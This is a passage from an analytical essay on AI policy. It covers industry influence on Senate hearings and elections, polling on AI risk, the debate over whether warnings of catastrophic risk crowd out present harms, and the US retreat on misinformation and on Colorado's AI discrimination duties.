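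The verdict on Australia seems harsh. Its government held roundtables and a virtual town hall, published an account of what it heard, responded to particular submissions and set up a temporary expert group on AI safeguards. The method also depends on what governments chose to document, so it can miss comments that changed an official's mind but left no trace in a report.

### Who testified in the Senate

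Witnesses at a hearing get much more time with legislators than people who file comments. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Across the six hearings, 21 witnesses gave a total of 15 hours of testimony.

Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but the study's list of witnesses supports a weaker claim. It classes eight of the 21 as purely industry representatives, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The total reaches 13 only if it includes former employees and researchers with industry ties, such as Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Elsewhere the study gives the industry's share as ten of sixteen, which does not match the list. Three witnesses represented publishers and broadcasters,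 but no working musician, illustrator or trade union official testified in this series.

Leach grouped short passages of testimony into themes and identified three framings that industry witnesses and senators shared. One was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI hoped future tools would help cure cancer and address climate change, but said current systems could not. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning that limitation.

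Another framing was that AI development is inevitable. William Dally of Nvidia testified that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Blumenthal doubted that a pause would ever happen. The last framing, which Leach calls AI nationalism, presents the success of American AI companies as a defence of American values against China. In Leach's view, these ideas made present harms seem worth accepting and strict regulation seem futile or un-American.

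Leach writes as a committed critic of the industry, starting from the view that AI models copy rather than learn and that companies exaggerate what the models can do. The study sets out to find how industry power works. It quotes representative passages but does not count how often each framing appeared or how often a witness challenged it. The order of events also doesn't always fit the idea that senators borrowed from industry. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, before Dally used it at the third.

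The hearings were also less one-sided than this account suggests, since one was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, both present concerns. Blumenthal believed AI was inevitable and thought a pause unrealistic, but he evidently still wanted to regulate AI, since he went on to sponsor the federal assessment bill with Josh Hawley.

### Lobbyists, fellows and election money

OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted more than 450 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 in 2022. These organisations spent more than $957 million on federal lobbying in 2023. That sum covers every subject they lobbied on, so it is only an upper limit on what they spent lobbying on AI.

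In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Many came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies now. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not promote particular policies or screen applicants for a belief in long-term risk.

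Both could be right, because a fellow can influence an office without instructions if nobody else there understands AI, and a foundation worried about catastrophe may attract applicants who share its worry. But there are only a dozen or so fellows, compared with hundreds of lobbying organisations, and their presence alone does not show that they changed a bill.

Money for elections came later and in larger amounts. Most of it went through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but may not donate to them. Leading the Future, the largest network, favours lighter regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network and its affiliates say they raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported.

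Its main rival, Public First, supports AI safety rules. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the nonprofit at its centre, Public First Action, had more than $50 million in April. Anthropic had given $20 million and was the only disclosed donor, since the law does not require the nonprofit to name the others. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that two Democratic operatives founded a third group, Guardrails Alliance, in June, with backers including union members and AI safety researchers.

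The two sides spent more evenly than these fundraising totals suggest. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June groups favouring lighter rules had spent $22 million on the 2026 elections, and groups favouring safety rules nearly $28 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, puts the two main networks' spending in the primaries at $50.7 million. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42 per cent, for or against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost, but thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

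Critics believe the industry is spending money to elect a Congress that won't regulate it, and they object to the secrecy of that spending. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Josh Vlasto, who helps to lead the network, told CNBC that legislators urgently needed to get the regulatory structure right while the technology was still in its "early innings". Anthropic's money raises a similar suspicion, because the company would help to shape the rules it has to follow. According to WYSU (2026), a public radio station, Anthropic backed the nonprofit for opposing federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards.

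It is doubtful whether the money worked. During the primaries, CNBC counted 25 winners among the 26 Leading the Future candidates whose races had finished, but a committee can achieve such a record by backing people who would have won anyway. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races backed losers. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future's side also lost the biggest bet of the general election, in that state. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

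The networks mainly disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI developers and whether states should be free to regulate them, two questions Congress was already debating. The networks' money probably did more to keep that dispute prominent than to promote action on copyright or discrimination, although neither side got the Congress it wanted.

### How a risk can worry most people and move few

When pollsters ask about one danger at a time, people usually express a great deal of worry about AI. In a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77 per cent that people would use it to stir up political chaos. In several other polls, about 60 per cent were concerned about losing control of AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) collects these figures and adds a June 2025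 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Of those respondents, 57 per cent worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships, but respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

The two kinds of result are compatible because people can worry about many issues at once but have to choose among them when asked to rank them. Suppose 60 of 100 voters worry about losing control of AI. A pollster can truthfully report a majority. But if each voter can sign only one petition, and 50 of those 60 worry more about their rent, their job or their children, only ten will sign the one about AI. A politician who counts signatures will then see AI as a minor issue.

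Trippenbach and colleagues forced such choices in a test with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The simplest scoring method subtracts "least likely" picks from "most likely" picks, so a message with 40 "most likely" and 15 "least likely" picks from 100 viewers scores 25.

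Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second worst in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This complicates the conclusion that people don't respond to warnings of catastrophe, since these weapons could also kill on a vast scale. The familiarity of a danger may affect people's responses more than its scale does.

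The researchers suggest three reasons why the prospect of extinction moves so few people: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own experience. All three effects have support in other fields, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether these effects explain reactions to AI. A simpler reason is that most people think such a catastrophe is unlikely, as other surveys in the same paper indicate.

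The test included only three messages about extinction, which cannot represent everything a campaigner might say, and one badly received message lowered the score of the whole mental health theme. Respondents also reported what would make them act, but nobody checked whether they did. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw losing one to AI as a political matter, so the winning theme might produce fewer petitions than expected from its score. However, the researchers take existential risk seriously themselves, so they are less likely to have wanted it to come last.

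Public priorities may also have shifted since 2025. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by October 2026 AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash.

Politicians risk less by ignoring an issue that ranks low with the public, and people who already have access to them matter more. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore advise campaigners to start with jobs and children, and to press for remedies that could also reduce catastrophic risk, such as independent audits and testing before release. They admit that legislators might stop at narrower measures, such as age limits on chatbots. In the first half of 2026, state legislatures passed far more laws on companion chatbots than on frontier models, which is some evidence both that concern for children moves legislators and that they may stop at narrower measures.

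## Does attention to catastrophe take attention away from present harms?

Warnings about extinction move few members of the public to act, but critics have long suspected that they influence governments at the expense of people AI is harming now. The displacement claim is that attention to catastrophic risk reduces attention to present harms. Critics usually called it "distraction", and it became a standard objection in the weeks around the May 2023 Statement on AI Risk.

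### The case for displacement

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, made the charge in a speech in Berlin that June. She saw an attempt to divert attention from bias, disinformation and mass surveillance to threats that may never arrive, according to Meyer (2023) in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*. She also told Context that meaningful regulation would have to come from the people most at risk of harm. Deborah Raji, who researches AI audits, argued the same month that a science-fiction story was distracting people from problems they could start working on immediately.

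Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* described two ways attention to catastrophe could take attention away from present harms. The first is that fear of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The second is that this fear lets company executives and technologists dominate the discussion and leaves other groups out.

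In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued that if runaway AI still depends on a scientific advance nobody can foresee, governments can do more good now by tackling existing harms. They also doubted that a society unwilling to deal with today's AI risks would manage future ones.

The fullest recent version of this argument comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on present risks and work on future risks could in theory help each other. They object to longtermism, which they define as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions.

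Loi and colleagues object partly on arithmetical grounds. If 100 trillion people might live in the future, a research programme that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 100 million lives on a simple expected-value calculation. The programme therefore outweighs a law that is certain to protect ten million people from discrimination, and with a large enough future population it would outweigh almost anything. They conclude that one framework "is designed to override the other".

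Loi and colleagues also point to the foundation Open Philanthropy, which has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. This is evidence of access, but it doesn't show that any present harm got less attention as a result. The foundation might otherwise have spent the money on something unrelated to AI, and Loi and colleagues don't name a bill that Heinrich dropped.

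Longtermism may also matter less than they think. A 1 per cent chance that AI will kill all eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. On this view the dispute is largely about forecasts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on a technology podcast. On existential risk, the guests differed much more over forecasts and causes than over values. Podcast guests are an unusual group, but the result suggests that better evidence could narrow the dispute.

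### What the claim has to show

The displacement claim has three premises: that governments have limited attention, that catastrophe takes a larger share of it, and that present harms get fewer laws or resources as a result.

Few people dispute that governments have limited attention. An opinion piece in Undark points out that money and attention are finite, and that the extinction statement itself used the word "priority". Even *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, grants that resource allocation is an issue. But the limit applies to everything a government does, and the total attention given to AI can grow, as it did in parliamentary speeches after 2023. Extra time for catastrophic risk might therefore be taken from subjects like fisheries or pensions rather than from deepfakes.

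The second premise is true only of some places and years. It fits London and Washington in late 2023, but not the American state committees on AI. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 44 per cent of the committees' reports discussed misinformation and none discussed AI pursuing its own goals. If those committees neglected a present harm, fear of rogue AI is unlikely to be the reason.

The third premise is a causal claim, but a present harm might get little attention for other reasons. *Brainrot* (2026) examines why AI companies and academics do little about addiction to AI and the loss of human skills. It suggests that they put more effort into risks that the law already covers, that are easy to identify or that affect company profits. If so, attention may have gone to hate speech, another present harm, instead of addiction.

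### What alarming headlines did to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public. Study 1, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; Study 2, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and Study 3, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by ideology and gender. Nobody could take part twice.

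One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate risks such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style.

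Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
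| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
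| Impact of immediate risks | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. The adjustment accounts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and 69 tests of effects that did not exist would produce three or four false positives on average at that threshold.

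The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. Only one result suggests that attention to catastrophe reduces concern about present harms. In Study 2, the headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate risks by 0.42 points, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 did not reproduce the drop, even though up to 1,200 people per group rated the impact of immediate risks, compared with about 250 in Study 2, where each person rated only one kind of outcome. The drop in Study 2 was therefore more likely due to chance, but a small effect remains possible.

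*Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, from the University of Zurich, reports that participants worried most about bias, misinformation, job losses and other ethical problems. Even people who had read about existential threats worried more about biased decisions and lost jobs than about those threats. Participants thought existential risks were less likely than immediate ones, but rated their impact about the same. That is odd, since extinction should rank above a biased decision on any scale of impact. Perhaps some people were rating how much an outcome would affect their own lives.

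### Why this does not settle what governments do

A participant can be very worried about both kinds of risk, but a committee has time for only a limited number of hearings, so attention to one risk can leave less time for the other. Catastrophic risk can lose out too, as it did when child safety took priority in the Senate in the summer of 2026. A widely shared worry can still come last when people have to choose, as in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues. Public concern is also a weak guide to which laws pass, as Baumgartner and colleagues found for American policy in general.

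*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that individuals are easily distracted, but not as evidence about what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

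Arvind Narayanan, who had made the case from urgency with Lazar and Howard in 2023, later withdrew the claim that attention to catastrophe displaces attention to present harms. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes him admitting that he was wrong about individual opinion and saying that the fear about advocacy coalitions has not come true either. He argued that since Biden's 2023 executive order, the coalitions behind AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

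### The philosophers' analysis and the trends of 2023

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument in formal steps. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

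They found little evidence that attention to catastrophe takes attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in AI debates, but tobacco and energy executives were prominent in debates about their industries too, and they usually played down the risks. Companies still respond to present harms when their reputations are at stake. In 2024, for instance, Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable". That same year, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk.

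Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the claim that attention to catastrophe takes attention away from present harms, though they allow for some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Their reconstruction leaves out scarcity, the premise that does most to make the claim persuasive. They address it only in their reply, noting that attention is not always zero-sum. A critic could accept that all four effects are weak and still say that legislators have too little time for both subjects. The political evidence also comes mainly from one governor and from Biden's order, which covered present harms but placed its firmest new duties on developers of dangerous models. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

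For trends, Swoboda and colleagues rely on a study of five indicators, which someone working in AI governance posted on an online forum in late 2023. Its author leans towards the side that worries about catastrophe.

| Indicator | What the forum study found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Biden's order covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, elections and workers' rights. But three of the four round tables on risk at Bletchley dealt with existential risk. | Most bills never become law |
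| Google searches | Interest in most present harms, and in the people who campaign on them, held steady or rose | Measures the public, not governments |
| Twitter followers | Campaigners on present harms gained followers at least as fast as before | Measures the public, not governments |
| Grants | Major foundations kept funding groups that work on present harms | Decisions can predate the alarm by months |
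| Environmental campaigns | Climate change may well draw attention from other environmental problems | Only an analogy |

The grants are the most concrete evidence. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, an increase from about $114,000 to about $443,000 a year.

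The forum study also estimated how searches for 14 topics moved with searches for existential risk, after allowing for interest in AI as a whole. Most links were too weak to distinguish from zero. Copyright had the clearest negative link. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their usual variation), searches for copyright fell by 0.3. This is the only sign in these data, and a faint one, that creators' concerns in particular lost attention. Searches for copyright still rose overall after the alarm, and the author acknowledges that the model probably leaves out other causes.

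None of these trends refutes the displacement claim, which is about how much attention present harms would have received without the alarm. Suppose a legislature passed ten laws on present harms in the year before the alarm and fifteen in the year after, but ChatGPT had meanwhile made every AI issue more pressing. Without the alarm, the legislature might have passed twenty such laws, in which case the alarm prevented five, or only twelve, in which case it helped to produce three. To tell which is true, researchers need a similar legislature that experienced ChatGPT but not the alarm, and neither study has one.

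The forum study also covers only a little more than half a year after the extinction statement, whereas a major law can take several years to pass.

### Could the two concerns help each other?

Brauner and Chan, who helped to collect signatures for the extinction statement, trace present and future harms to the same causes in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023). One is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. They cite an American health system's software for allocating care by need. The software estimated need from past spending, so it discriminated against Black patients, on whom the health system had historically spent less. People who fear catastrophe worry that a far more capable AI system could likewise pursue a poor substitute for the goal its designers intended. The other cause is competition without much accountability, which rewards companies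 for releasing systems before anyone has checked them properly.

Because present harms and catastrophic risks have common causes, the same measures may help with both. Brauner and Chan recommend independent audits, public oversight of computing power and human control of critical decisions. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) adds that many technical safety methods, such as those that make systems harder to manipulate, already address problems in current AI.

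Present harms could also make a catastrophe more likely, as *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues. Loi and colleagues describe a similar chain, in which human rights violations weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against an existential threat. Neither work estimates how likely this is. But people concerned about catastrophe and people concerned about present harms can support the same law for different reasons, and *Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommends this kind of limited agreement.

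Audits might help address both catastrophic risks and present harms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) compares its proposed audit topics with the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents. The topics covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier models, such as driverless car accidents, and those that caused no very significant harm.

Audits and incident reports that cover only frontier AI can help with present harms from the largest chatbots, but much less with biased decisions by specialised software. Brauner and Chan's two main examples are the health software and a system that led the Dutch tax authority to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of families of fraud. Neither was a frontier model, so an audit of frontier developers would have missed both. Incident reports under laws like California's SB 53 would cover a model that escapes its developer's control,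 but not a landlord's tenant-screening program.

Some critics distrust audits for a different reason. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* warns that campaigners who wanted to challenge how companies extract data and exploit labour may end up administering safety checks instead. For example, an audit that finds a model safe does not help an illustrator who objects to the model being trained on her work.

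Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics also rarely work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 conference papers and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. Yet about half of the researchers with at least two papers had done work that touched on both. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to classify more than 3,500 papers by how they dealt with the other field. It rated 95.4 per cent as disengaged, 59 papers as building bridges and 32 as openly hostile. Most researchers seem neither to help nor to oppose the other field, though a specialised paper may have no reason to mention it.

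### Could both lose to competitiveness?

Present harms did not get more attention when catastrophic risk fell from favour in 2025, though they should have if concern about catastrophe had been crowding them out. The Trump administration asked for references to misinformation to be removed from federal guidance on AI risk, and Britain dropped bias from its AI institute's remit on the same day it dropped "safety" from the institute's name. Both governments were talking about growth and competition. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* offers a related explanation, arguing that the promise of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, makes the industry's current course look inevitable and essential to American dominance. On this account, hope of great benefits, rather than fear of disaster, takes attention away from present harms.

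This is better evidence than the trends of 2023, but not conclusive. The change of government in Washington affected both concerns, so it could have hidden a smaller trade-off between them. When Congress took up catastrophic risk again in 2026, the leading bill dropped the earlier draft's measures on fraud and job losses. That looks like displacement, although the bill's sponsors left states free to act on most present harms.

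Attention to present harms might also take attention away from catastrophe. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* contends that the association with AI ethics made "safety" a toxic word in Washington, which hurt people trying to warn about catastrophe, but it offers no systematic evidence for this. Hoes and Gilardi's data could at least test the effect on public opinion, since one of their groups read only about immediate risks.

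### What data would settle the question?

Researchers could compare American states, since ChatGPT reached all of them but only some took up bills on frontier models. Suppose two similar states each pass six laws a year on present harms, and one of them then takes up a frontier-model bill. If that state passes nine laws on present harms the next year while the other passes twelve, the bill probably displaced some of them, even though both totals rose. If it passes fourteen to the other's twelve, the two concerns probably reinforced each other. If both states drop to four while competing for data centres, concern about competitiveness is the better explanation.

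The hard part is finding similar states to compare. California, New York and Illinois have enacted or passed frontier AI laws, but they might have legislated more on technology anyway. States where a frontier bill narrowly failed would make better comparisons than states where nobody proposed one. Researchers would need to count staff, budgets and enforcement cases as well as laws, and sort them into the same categories every year.

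Committee records could provide evidence sooner. Researchers could collect the calendars of committees that handle AI and ask committee staff why hearings were postponed and what replaced them. They could then check whether hearings on discrimination or privacy were replaced more often after a sudden alarm, such as the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, than in the months before it.

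## What became of misinformation, privacy and civil rights?

US policy on different present harms has diverged since 2025, although the displacement claim implies that they gain or lose attention together. Congress passed a law against sexual deepfakes, for instance, while the Trump administration closed offices that tracked foreign disinformation. Partisanship could explain the split. On this account, issues that divided the parties, such as misinformation and bias, lost federal support, while those that worried both parties, such as child safety, sexual deepfakes and fraud, gained laws. This explanation fits much of the record, but it fits Colorado's retreat on discrimination and the lack of a federal privacy law less well.

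### Misinformation and free speech

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and reducing the harms an AI system might cause. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that AI will shape how people learn, work and follow the news, so government policy must not interfere with free expression. Many Republicans also believed that Biden officials had used the label "misinformation" to press social media companies to suppress lawful opinions. The opposing argument is that a government can expose a foreign forgery without stopping anyone from speaking.

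The instruction to revise NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) had little direct effect. CSET pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation, although a companion guide on generative AI does. Companies follow the framework voluntarily, so deleting a word from it does not free anyone from a legal duty. In August 2026, a year after the plan, NIST's web page for the framework still described the revision as in progress. The instruction probably mattered more as a signal to agencies about what to stop working on.

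Cuts to staff and grants went further. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which investigated covert foreign attempts to influence Americans. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation, which he accused of censoring Americans. The same month, the National Science Foundation ended grants for misinformation research. None of these bodies worked only on AI, so a count of AI policy documents would not include these cuts.

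States run by both parties had meanwhile tried to control election deepfakes. Texas and California passed laws in 2019. In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down two newer California laws. One required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content, and Mendez found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The other restricted the distribution of such content, and he found that it violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. One of the plaintiffs, Christopher Kohls, had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad that imitated her voice, which shows how a law broad enough to cover convincing fakes can easily cover satire too.

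Campaigns used AI far more in the 2026 midterms than in 2024. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) cites a count by Poynter, a journalism institute, that found a more than 3,000-fold increase. That implies spending of only about $60,000 in 2024, so the ratio mostly reflects how little the trackers found that year. Republican-affiliated groups accounted for about 90 per cent of the advertisements.

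Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) describes uses of AI ranging from replacing stock footage to fabricating a monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. At least 155 of them, or more than 70 per cent, did not disclose this. Many of the undisclosed videos may not have misled anyone, since an AI-made shot of a wheat field, for example, does not misrepresent a candidate.

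This attention led to no new federal duty. The proposed ban on deceptive AI in federal elections had only been introduced when Steptoe listed it. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission decided not to write a rule on AI and to rely on an existing ban on fraudulently speaking in another candidate's name. That ban would cover some deepfakes but does not require an AI label.

### How Colorado dropped its duty to prevent discrimination

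Discrimination got further than misinformation, because Colorado made preventing it a legal duty. The duty never took effect.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered "high-risk" systems, those that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar necessities. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), both developers and deployers (the businesses that use a system) had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law presumed that a deployer had taken such care if it followed a list of steps that included running a risk management programme, assessing each system's impact and reviewing each system every year for discrimination. The attorney general could still try to prove otherwise.

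The bill passed the House by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, reports in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it in May 2024 despite "reservations". Attempts to amend the law failed in 2025. But legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*.

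On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI discrimination law, and the federal government joined the case two weeks later. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) presents the case as a conflict between developers' freedom of speech and rules on algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department (2026) based its argument on constitutional equal protection, objecting that Colorado required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, in which a practice hurts one group more than another, but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. Brett Shumate, head of the department's Civil Division, argued that laws like Colorado's force AI models to "produce false results".

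The main argument for covering unintentional effects is that software can discriminate without anyone intending it to. Brauner and Chan give the example of health software that disadvantaged Black patients although nobody had designed it to. A law that required proof of intent would not have covered that software.

Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the law on 27 April. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, which had passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

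| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No separate duty; older civil rights laws still apply |
| Impact assessments and annual reviews | Expected of deployers | None |
| Discrimination that a deployer discovers | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No duty to report |
| Notice that a system is in use | Yes | Yes, and a prominent public notice is enough |
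| Correcting wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Review by a human | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

The surviving duties mostly help individuals after a decision has gone against them. Within 30 days, a deployer must explain in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. The person can then ask for a human review. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the reviewer must be trained for the job, have the authority to overturn the decision, and consider the available evidence, and may not simply default to the software's output.

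These rights do much less to expose a pattern of discrimination. Suppose a large property company's screening program accepts 60 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants with similar finances. Each of the 70 rejected Black applicants may get an accurate explanation, but none can see the gap from their own case. The annual review in the 2024 act was meant to find such gaps. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the new law removed the duty to prevent such discrimination.

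An applicant who suspects discrimination can still sue under the state's older civil rights law. The 2026 act makes that law somewhat easier to use against AI because developers and deployers can both be held liable, each according to its share of the fault. It also cancels most contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to the same concern about overregulation that motivated the federal campaign to preempt state laws and the European Union's decision to delay parts of its AI law. A bipartisan committee recommended the changes. The partisan explanation fits this episode poorly, because a Democratic legislature voted almost unanimously to end the old duty under a Democratic governor. The federal lawsuit added pressure, but Polis had doubts about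 the law two years earlier.

Nobody can yet enforce the new duties, which apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's case could delay enforcement beyond that date. Legislators gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department already has consumer protection staff, but the amount suggests that legislators did not expect many cases.

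Weiser's department said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) objected that such a policy does not bind future enforcement and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. EPIC and two other consumer and child-protection groups asked for stronger rules. Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must report the number of cases.

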